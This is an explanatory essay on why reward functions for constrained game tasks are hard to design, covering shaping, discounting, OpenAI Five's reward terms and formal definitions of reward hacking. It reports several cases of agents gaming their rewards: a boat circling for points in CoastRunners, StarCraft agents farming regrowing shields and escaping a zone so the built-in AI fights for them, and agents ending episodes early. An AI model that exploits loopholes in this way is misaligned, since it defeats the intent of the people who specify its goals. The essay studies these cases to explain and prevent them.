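# Why reward functions are hard to design for complex games with many constraints

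## What a reward function is and what a game task asks of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number after each action. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that lead to a higher total. The numbers come from a second program, the reward function, which a human designer usually writes.

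Researchers have long tested reinforcement learning on games, and its agents have beaten top professionals at Go and at the racing game Gran Turismo. Game studios also want to use agents to test levels and to control non-player characters (NPCs), the characters that software plays. Studios want much more from a character than winning. They may want a soldier to reach the objective, stay out of the minefield, not fire on people who surrender, and move like a trained human. The designer has to express all of these requirements through the reward, which is a single number at each step.

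### One small game

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies how people write reward functions, using Hungry Thirsty, a game small enough to follow by hand. The game takes place on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls between some of the squares. One play of the game, called an episode, lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only on the food square and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The designer wants the agent to be fed for as many steps as possible.

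The state is the situation at a given moment, which here means the square the agent occupies, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Sixteen squares with two yes-or-no conditions make 64 states. The six actions are the four moves, eating and drinking. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and for this game one could write it as a table with 64 rows. Commercial games have far too many states for a table, so a neural network represents the policy instead.

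Learning then runs in a loop. The policy picks an action, the game moves to a new state, the reward function returns a number, and a learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the policy. At first the actions are close to random. These numbers are the agent's only information about what the designer intends.

The plainest reward for Hungry Thirsty is 1 for each step that leaves the agent fed and 0 for every other step. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Designers usually discount later rewards, which means multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an episode lasts only six steps. The agent starts on the water square, thirsty, with the food three squares away, and thirst does not return on the way. With γ = 0.9 the sum looks like this:

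| Step | Action | Reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | drink | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | move | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | move | 0 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 3 | move | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 4 | eat | 1 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| 5 | eat | 1 | 0.590 | 0.590 |

The return is about 1.25, whereas without discounting it would be 2. An agent that wasted one step on the way would eat only once and earn 0.59, so the direct route earns more even though the reward function has no term for the route taken.

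The discount factor, γ, changes what the designer is asking the agent to do. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) gives the rule of thumb that the agent takes account of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is about 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and two at γ = 0.5. The longest walk between food and water on this board is nine steps. At γ = 0.5, a meal at the end of that walk counts for about 0.002 times as much as a meal now.

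People who write reward functions easily forget that an agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over time. Booth and colleagues asked 30 participants, mostly doctoral students with a background in reinforcement learning, to choose one reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. One participant chose −1.0 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1.0 for neither. These numbers are nearly unobjectionable as a ranking of situations, but they fail as a reward function because the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink for the rest of the episode. Standing there earns 0.3 on most steps. Eating earns more while it lasts, but thirst soon interrupts it, and the agent then receives −1.0 for each step it takes back to the water while hungry and thirsty. Of the participants, 83% described their choices as a ranking of this sort, and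 only 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

### From a wanted behaviour to a trained agent

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), a study from the game company Ubisoft and the Mila institute, breaks the designer's work into four steps. The designer describes the behaviour the agent should show, codes a reward function whose best policy is that behaviour, trains an agent on it, and checks whether the agent behaves as described. If it does not, the designer changes something and trains the agent again.

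When an agent misbehaves, it is hard to know what to change, because the misbehaviour alone does not reveal its cause. The description may have left something out, or the code may favour a different policy from the one the designer had in mind. It is also possible that the description and the code are both right but training stopped short of the best policy. Roy and colleagues point out that current algorithms for training neural networks are not guaranteed to find it.

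Booth and colleagues measured how badly this can mislead. They took 107 reward functions that participants had written, all of which made the right policy the best one on at least the easier layouts of the board, and trained agents on each with several standard algorithms. Under one of these reward functions, agents trained with DDQN accumulated an average of about 232,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 per episode. With A2C, the total was 107. The gap was smaller but still present in a repeat with 30 agents per algorithm. A designer using A2C would have seen an agent that hardly ever ate, and might well have rewritten a reward function that had little wrong with it. Under a different reward function, agents learned well with a discount factor of γ = 0.8 but poorly when only that was changed, to γ = 0.99.

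DeepMind (2020) separates the design of algorithms, which should produce agents that collect high reward, from the design of rewards, which should capture the outcome people want. When an agent exploits a loophole in its reward function, the algorithm has worked but the reward design has failed. This distinction suggests a partial test for the source of misbehaviour, which is to compare the trained agent's return with the return that the wanted behaviour would earn. If the misbehaving agent scores higher, the reward function is at fault. If it scores lower, training fell short, although the reward function may also be wrong.

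Booth and colleagues could also calculate a near-optimal policy for each reward function by sweeping repeatedly through every state, because their task had only 64 states. A commercial game has far too many states for this. A studio can instead ask a person to play the character and score the recording, but that only helps where a person can demonstrate what the designer wants.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a reward function is correct either. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' final reward functions favoured the right policy. When Booth and colleagues moved the food and water to opposite corners, the share fell to 47%. A designer who tested only on the easy layout would have accepted some faulty reward functions.

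In practice, designers mostly adjust the reward function by trial and error until the result looks acceptable. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same habit outside games. All eight research teams that explained their process had set up a weighted sum and then adjusted it by hand until the agent drove satisfactorily. The person adjusting the sum may not be the person who knows what good behaviour looks like. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) recreated this situation in a study where practitioners had to choose reward functions to suit somebody else's preferences.

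### Four kinds of constraint

A constraint is a requirement the agent must meet while it pursues its main goal. Game tasks have many constraints, which differ in how much the game enforces them and how much is left to the designer.

Some constraints are rules of the game engine, the software that runs the game world. The agent in Hungry Thirsty cannot walk through a wall, and if it tries to eat while thirsty, nothing happens. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* defines an action in a board game as a legal move, so illegal moves never come up. The reward function need not mention rules like these, because every policy obeys them, including the random one at the start of training.

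A designer can leave rules out of the reward function only as far as the engine enforces them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, notes that human players respect many limits out of common sense, while an agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented". In one case, researchers built a hide-and-seek game on a playing field without edges, and the hiding team learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. In another, agents learning to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II found that if they left a certain zone, the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought competently for them. The researchers responded by changing the zone's programming so that the engine enforced the limit they had assumed. That remedy is attractive when the designer controls the engine and can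 say exactly what to forbid.

Measurable limits are different because the engine lets the agent violate them, though violations are easy to detect. Roy and colleagues built a navigation game in which the agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy tank from being empty 99% of the time. A single line of code can check whether the agent is standing in lava, but nothing stops the agent from walking in, so the designer subtracts a penalty for every step it spends there.

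Even this simple case poses a problem, because the limit applies to the share of steps over a long stretch of play, while the penalty applies to one step at a time. In a 200-step episode, a 1% allowance is two steps in lava, but the third step gets the same penalty as the first. Whether the trained agent ends up under 1% depends on how large the penalty is relative to the rest of the reward, and the designer finds out only after training.

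With a soft rule, such as fair play, it is harder to tell what the code should detect. In a racing game where drivers must not cause collisions, the engine registers every contact between two cars but not who was to blame, which stewards in real races argue about even with video replays. People can often recognise a foul reliably in context without having a definition that a programmer could implement. The designer can penalise all contact, which risks producing a timid driver that gives way to everyone, or penalise only certain contacts, which requires specifying which ones.

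Style is vaguer still, since there may be no single moment at which the agent breaks it. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) describe work at the publisher Electronic Arts on a football goalkeeper meant to behave like a human professional and an infantry soldier meant to move believably. They did not aim for superhuman skill, because players find it frustrating to face. They call translating such aims into explicit reward functions "often difficult and unintuitive". Playtesters judged that the goalkeeper's new behaviour looked more human, but they cannot supply a numerical reward at every step of a training run.

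A designer sometimes gets much of the desired style without rewarding it. The soldier's reward covered only progress towards a target point and collisions with obstacles, yet the trained soldier moved more smoothly and naturally than the studio's existing one. This is most likely because the old system steered soldiers along a coarse map of walkable surfaces, while the new one could produce continuous movement. The designer can't rely on this, though, because if the next training run produced an odd, jerky gait that reached the target just as fast, the return would not reflect the difference.

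The agent cannot break engine rules, but it will reliably follow a measurable limit, a soft rule or a style only if breaking it lowers the return. The designer has to make sure that the reward function does this.

### Comprehensive and precise

A reward function must be comprehensive and precise. It is comprehensive if everything the designer cares about affects the return, so an agent that neglects any part of the intended objective gets a lower return. It is precise if each part of the function takes effect in exactly the situations the designer intends.

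A reward function can meet the demand for precision or the demand for comprehensiveness without meeting both. In Hungry Thirsty, counting the steps on which the agent is fed is precise, but it would not be comprehensive if the designer also wanted the agent to avoid trampling a flower bed. A racing reward that penalizes every contact covers collisions, but it is imprecise because it also penalizes a driver who is hit by someone else.

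Some goals are easy to define precisely. Dharna and colleagues note that a program can readily detect a win in the dungeon game NetHack, but wins are too rare to learn from. They contrast this with goals that are hard to define exactly, such as a suitably polite tone of conversation.

It is hard to make a reward function comprehensive because designers think in examples. Roy explains that a designer usually pictures particular scenes and writes a reward that works in them, but the agent, exploring a large world, reaches scenes that nobody pictured. The result can be reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the written reward but fails the intended objective. The obvious fix is to add a term for whatever was missing, but each new term needs its own precise definition and goes into the same sum as the others. According to Roy, the effect of such an edit is difficult to foresee because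 rewards accumulate over time, discounting reweights them, and the parts of the reward compete.

The evidence has to support or refute the claim that it is hard to make a reward function comprehensive, hard to make it precise, and harder to do either when many constraints apply at once. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that turning desired behaviour into a reward can be difficult, especially in complex environments such as racing.

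Some of the difficulty of designing a reward function exists before anyone adds a constraint. Hungry Thirsty has one goal, one complication and no soft rules, yet 53% of the participants submitted a reward function that did not encode the task. They had an hour and a single game to work on, so the exact figure may not carry over to a studio. Measuring what constraints contribute requires keeping the game the same and varying their number. Roy and colleagues did this in their navigation game and found that, as they went from one constraint to three, the proportion of the reward functions they tried that produced a successful agent kept falling.

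## Stating the goal and guiding the learner with one signal

A reward function defines success, since the policy with the highest return is the right answer to the problem the designer posed. It also has to help the agent find that policy. A reward that does one of these well often does the other badly, even before the designer adds any constraints.

### Sparse and dense reward

A sparse reward is given only at rare events, such as winning a match. It is usually easy to state correctly, because a rule like "1 for a win and 0 for anything else" has little ambiguity. It is hard to learn from because the algorithm improves the policy by comparing actions that led to more reward with actions that led to less. Until the agent first wins, every action has led to the same reward, zero. Even after a win, the algorithm has to determine which of thousands of actions contributed to it.

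Discounting makes this worse in long games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that takes about 20,000 steps in a match of the team game Dota 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.998, a win at the end of such a match is worth about 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> of its full value at the start. Increasing γ to 0.99996 raises that fraction to 0.45, but the return then depends on nearly everything that happens in the match, and the agent needs far more play to tell a good action from a lucky one.

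A dense reward is one the agent receives at most steps. The designer might reward progress along a track, damage to an enemy or, as in Gran Turismo, passing another car. The agent then gets useful feedback from the first minutes of training. However, each of these rewards is the designer's guess about what leads to winning, and the agent will maximise their total even where a higher total doesn't make it more likely to win.

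### A checkpoint that pays too well

Suppose a racing game gives a reward of 5 for crossing the finish line, which ends the episode. An agent driving at random almost never gets there, so the designer adds a checkpoint 20 steps before the finish that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent crosses it. The agent can then turn around and cross the checkpoint again every 10 steps.

When an agent with γ = 0.99 crosses the checkpoint, its return from circling forever is 1 + 0.99<sup>10</sup> + 0.99<sup>20</sup> + … = 1/(1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>), or about 10.5. If it drives on to the finish instead, it gets 1 for the crossing plus 5 × 0.99<sup>20</sup> (about 4.1) for the prize. The total is about 5.1, less than half the return from circling. A time limit of 200 steps doesn't help much, because 20 crossings are worth about 9.1.

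The designer could raise the prize, but it would have to exceed about 11.6 for finishing to give a higher return than looping. That threshold depends on how quickly the agent can get round the loop, which the designer may not know exists. It also depends on the discount factor. If the designer chose γ = 0.999 to make the agent look further ahead, the prize would have to exceed about 101, because the agent would give nearly full weight to crossings hundreds of steps away.

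Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an account of a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Shaping means adding reward beyond what defines the task, to help the agent learn. Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to a short chain of states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it can keep collecting reward forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the two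 steps total −2, the same as without shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

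Over an episode of three steps, which takes the agent through states s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub>, the shaping rewards contribute the following to the return:

| Step | Shaping reward | Contribution after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) | γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) |
| 1 | γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>) | γ<sup>2</sup>Φ(s<sub>2</sub>) − γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) |
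| 2 | γΦ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>2</sub>) | γ<sup>3</sup>Φ(s<sub>3</sub>) − γ<sup>2</sup>Φ(s<sub>2</sub>) |

The potentials of the states in between appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves γ<sup>3</sup>Φ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), or γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(s<sub>N</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) for an episode of N steps. The agent can't influence Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) because it doesn't choose where it starts. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(s<sub>N</sub>) is zero. Every policy's return from a given start then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

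In the racing game, the designer would replace the reward of 1 with a potential of 1 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else. An agent receives 0.99 when it arrives at the checkpoint and −1 when it leaves on the next step, which is −0.99 after one more step of discounting. The two cancel, so circling earns zero and finishing is again the better policy.

The condition that the potential must be zero when an episode ends is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 100 and the other with no reward. If the unrewarded exit has a potential of 1,000 and the rewarded exit has a potential of 10, the agent receives 1000γ at the unrewarded exit and 100 + 10γ at the rewarded one. It therefore prefers the unrewarded exit at any γ above about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero removes the problem. The same rule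 applies to any state where a time limit ends the episode, which matters for games because training runs often stop matches after a fixed number of steps.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if the designer knows nothing special about the environment, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward sure to leave the best policy unchanged. Any other bonus for moving between states might be harmless in a particular game, but the designer would have to show that from the game's details.

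### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward as written. If the task reward itself includes the reward of 1 per crossing, perhaps because the designer used the game's own score, circling remains the best policy after shaping. Shaping therefore could not have fixed the behavior of the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled for points instead of finishing. It also cannot add a constraint that the designer forgot.

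The theorem doesn't tell the designer how to choose Φ either. It holds equally for a potential that is highest in a dead end, and an agent trained with one would waste time there before learning better. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the highest return the agent can expect from each state, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train an agent, so in practice people estimate it. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential combines the number of flags collected with the estimated number of steps for the trip. This approach suits games with clear subgoals. It is much less useful for making a soldier move believably, because style doesn't depend on how far the agent has got.

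Even an ideal potential may not help. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid and used the ideal potential throughout. The algorithm estimates the return from each action in each state, and the researchers varied only the starting value of these estimates. Agents learned quickly when every estimate started at zero, but had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps when every estimate started at −1 or at 1.

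The reason is that the shaping rewards in this experiment were exactly zero for a best action and negative for any other. If every estimate starts at 1, each action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. If every estimate starts at −1, even a mediocre action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating it. Wiewiora had already proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential Φ to the starting estimates, at least for simple algorithms that store their estimates in a table. Those starting estimates are hard to control in neural networks, so Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting the potential of every non-final state by a constant instead.

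They also point out that when a potential changes smoothly, a step in the right direction can earn a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. The shaping rewards still cancel over the episode, so the best policy doesn't change, but early in training the agent reacts to individual rewards before it has learned what they add up to.

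How much time good shaping can save is less clear. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) found that potential-based shaping can change one theoretical measure of difficulty, the worst-case expected cost of getting from one state to another, by at most a factor of two. Practical gains may not follow this measure closely, but the result is a reason not to expect shaping alone to make a very hard task easy.

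### Agents that end the episode early or drag it out

Designers often add a constant to the reward at every step, such as a small penalty to make the agent hurry or a small bonus to keep it alive. This would make no difference in Hungry Thirsty, because every episode lasts 200 steps and the constant would add the same total to every policy's reward. But when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts, negative rewards at each step encourage it to end the episode and positive ones encourage it to continue. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses this rule to choose the sign of its rewards.

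Suppose a designer wants an agent to hurry to the exit of a platform game, so the agent receives −1 for each step and +50 for reaching the exit, which is 200 steps away. There is also a pit 10 steps away, and falling into it ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, walking to the exit yields about −86.6 in discounted step penalties and +6.7 from the discounted exit reward, for a total of about −80. Walking to the pit yields about −9.6. The best policy is therefore to jump into the pit, and it remains the best until the exit reward exceeds about 575.

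Penalties for breaking rules can have the same effect. An agent that has not yet learned to avoid lava may learn that it loses less by ending the episode than by continuing to practise. Potential-based shaping does not fix this because the incentive to end in the right place has to come from the task reward, as Müller and Kudenko note.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows both effects in experiments where a separate network rewarded agents for resembling examples of good behaviour. When the rewards were always positive, the agents failed the task in every environment and each episode ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In an environment with several ways to end an episode, agents with negative rewards finished sooner but completed the task less often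 than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative.

This bias is easy to overlook because it sometimes helps. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that differ only in whether every step gives a reward of 1 or −1. An algorithm biased toward ending episodes scores well on the negative version without learning anything about the task, but its poor score on the positive version reveals the bias.

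Removing the constant does not always work. *Learning to Locomote*, a 2020 study of simulated walking, compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for each step on which a two-legged walker had not fallen, and tested the trained walkers without the bonus. With no bonus, the agent had too much trouble discovering a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, did clearly better than both.

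### Two ways to guide an agent through a long match

OpenAI Five, the agent that Berner and colleagues built, beat the world champions of Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Berner and colleagues wanted only to win, but they trained the agent on a dense reward with more than 20 terms. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
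|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | whole team |
| Destroying barracks | 6 | whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | whole team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | whole team |
| Dying | −1 | one hero |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | one hero |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | one hero |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | one hero |

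The negative reward for killing an enemy corrects for double counting. A kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the designers judged the total too high. Someone who read or edited the kill reward without looking at the other two would mistake the negative value for an error.

The designers scaled every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6<sup>T/10</sup>, where T is the number of minutes played. Barracks are worth more than a win before scaling, but after half an hour they are worth about 1.3, while a win is still worth 5. Without the scaling, the algorithm would have neglected the opening, because heroes grow much stronger during a match and collect far more reward late on.

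Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they state that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero gets reward for gaining gold but does not lose that reward when it spends or loses the gold, so the rewards don't cancel out.

The designers also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. *Dota Reward Function*, posted by OpenAI team member dfarhi (2018), explains that this stops the two teams from finding ways for both to gain. Without it, two copies of the agent playing each other might have earned high rewards by collecting gold without fighting. The subtraction also rewards defence, because saving a tower denies the enemy a reward.

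Another adjustment, which they named team spirit, controlled how far heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earns ρ<sub>i</sub> and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r<sub>i</sub> = (1 − τ)ρ<sub>i</sub> + τρ̄,

where τ (tau) runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one hero earns 0.5 and the other four earn nothing, so that the average is 0.1. At τ = 0.2 the hero receives 0.42 and each teammate 0.02. At τ = 0.97 the hero receives about 0.11 and each teammate about 0.10. In the 2018 version of the reward, τ rose from the lower of these values to the higher during training. A hero first learned from the results of its own actions, and only later did it have a reason to make sacrifices for the team.

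This case is some evidence against the view that rewards for complex games are hard to design. The team wrote the reward once, using its members' knowledge of the game, made only minor changes afterwards, and found that it worked fairly well. But the objective was unusually simple to state. The heroes did not have to play like humans or follow any rule the game did not enforce. Hand-written scripts also handled some decisions, including which items to buy.

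Berner and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without the guidance, in which they rewarded only the result of the match and extended the agent's horizon from three minutes to an hour. The agent reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. It needed much more play than an agent with the dense reward and was weaker in the opening. A sparse reward was enough to learn a good deal of Dota 2, but the experiment was too small to show whether it could have produced a champion-level agent.

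DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in the same year, got its guidance mainly from human play. Its basic reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent learned to imitate a large collection of human matches, so it already played competently when it started learning from results. Later training also gave it some extra reward for following strategies from human games. DeepMind therefore didn't have to assign a reward to each tower or unit of gold, but the method depended on records of human matches, which a studio won't have for an unreleased game.

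### Shaping that changes during training

OpenAI's team changed the discount factor, γ, as well as the team spirit during training. In one run, they raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a reward lost half its value when delayed by five minutes instead of 46 seconds. The guidance an agent needs may change as it learns, and much recent research lets the shaping reward change too. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews this work and examines when such changes leave the best policy unchanged.

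It can still hold if the designer changes only the potential. If Φ<sub>k</sub> is the potential at step *k*, the shaping reward becomes γΦ<sub>k+1</sub>(s′) − Φ<sub>k</sub>(s), which uses the new potential for the state the agent enters and the old one for the state it leaves. The value added when the agent enters a state then equals the value subtracted when it leaves one step later, so the terms cancel as before, given the same condition at the end of the episode.

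Many common training algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which can break this pairing. If the program updates the potential of the arrival state in a stored step but keeps the old value for the departure state, the cancellation fails. Updating both restores it, but the rewards for old experience then change with every revision, so the network has to keep learning new values for the same events. The theorem does not cover how well the network will learn under these changes.

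Many useful bonuses are not potentials. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and shrinks as they become familiar. It helps in games with sparse rewards, but it can change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 method by Forbes and colleagues that corrects the bonus during training, using the agent's estimates of future reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the method kept the benefit of the bonus, while earlier corrections did no better than no bonus.

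In Bahrpeyma's review, no dynamic shaping method both chose its shaping by measured results and guaranteed that the best policy stayed exactly the same. The review did not search the literature systematically, however, and the theory does not rule out such a method. A designer who adjusts bonuses by hand until the agent performs well also chooses by results and has no such guarantee. Adjusting a potential instead would keep the guarantee, as long as the designer can express the guidance as a judgement of how promising each state is.

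## What happens when the reward leaves something out

The guarantees for shaping assume that the task reward already describes what the designer wants. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where it did not, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

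The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its arrival to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Circling also earned more points than a boat could get by completing the course normally, so the fault was in the reward rather than the training.

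The reward left out progress and finishing position. People don't need points for those because they already know that the aim of a race is to win, but the agent had only the score. DeepMind describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That description fits the targets' role for human players, but this agent had no separate reward for finishing that the targets could supplement.

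Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had lacked a lagoon. The same reward function could therefore work on one track and fail on another, so a designer cannot tell whether it leaves something out just by reading its code.

### Similar omissions in other games

Dharna and colleagues collected several related cases, including one from a 2021 NetHack competition. Teams commonly trained agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters there.

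In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in StarCraft II, agents received reward for damaging an enemy's health or shield, but the reward did not account for some enemies regrowing their shields. The agents learned to spare these enemies, wait for their shields to recover and then shoot the shields down again. If an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it outright earns 100 points of reward, but every extra round of shield damage earns another 50. Subtracting a point of reward for every point of shield regained would have made the cycle worth roughly nothing, because the gains and losses would cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping.

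To encourage an agent to explore Pokémon Red, its developer, Whidden, rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from all the screens it had stored. The agent soon left the first room, but then stayed in a part of the starting town where moving water, flowers and characters kept combining into new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

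### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J<sub>1</sub>(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the written reward, and J<sub>2</sub>(π) its expected return under the intended one. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

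J<sub>1</sub>(π) < J<sub>1</sub>(π′) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) > J<sub>2</sub>(π′).

A written reward and an intended reward form a hackable pair if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the written return but lowers the intended one. In CoastRunners, π would be racing and π′ circling. If no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and an agent that raises its written return can never lower its intended return.

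Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot earns more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but it can't increase its reward by making the owner worse off. As a rough rule in this example, an omission is safe if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the reward includes.

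This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time. The written return is 1 for the first robot and 0.9 for the second, but the intended returns are 1 and 1.9, so the written reward favours the worse robot.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, and neither function gives every policy the same return, the two are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping preserves that ranking. Under these conditions, a reward that leaves out something that affects the ranking is hackable.

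This happens because a return is a weighted sum. It adds up the reward for each state and action, multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. Small changes to a policy that acts partly at random can shift these expected counts slightly in many directions. Unless the same changes improve the return under both reward functions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. The theorem also holds among only the policies that are close to the best under the written reward.

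With a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random, there is always some unhackable reward function that ranks policies differently from the intended one. But a designer can't tell from this whether the function they have written is unhackable.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Video games broadly fit these assumptions, because a computer has finite memory and a designer can include in the state any history that a rule needs. Neural networks usually choose actions partly at random during training, so the stricter result is the relevant one.

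However, almost every practical reward function is hackable by this standard, including many that work. OpenAI Five's reward for gold and towers almost certainly ranks some policies differently than a reward for winning alone would, yet the system trained on it beat the Dota 2 world champions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the harm is tiny or training never reaches the policies they rank differently.

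*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what designers worry about. The definition assumes a base policy, such as typical human play, and a written reward that correlates with the intended reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the written reward earns less of the intended reward than the base policy does. A studio could use its existing scripted character as the base policy and check whether the trained agent does worse. The circling boat would count as reward hacking, but an agent that raced well and hit a few unnecessary targets would not.

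### What happens to the goals left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the things a person cares about when an agent maximises only some of them. Its model describes the world as a list of attributes, each with a minimum value. The person wants more of every attribute, but the written reward includes only some. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once these are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

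Suppose an agent runs a city in a strategy game and divides 100 workers among food, gold, culture and health. If *n* workers produce √n units, an even split gives 5 units of each, or 20 in total. The designer values every unit equally but writes a reward that counts only food and gold:

| Workers on food, gold, culture, health | Written reward | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10 | 20 |
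| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
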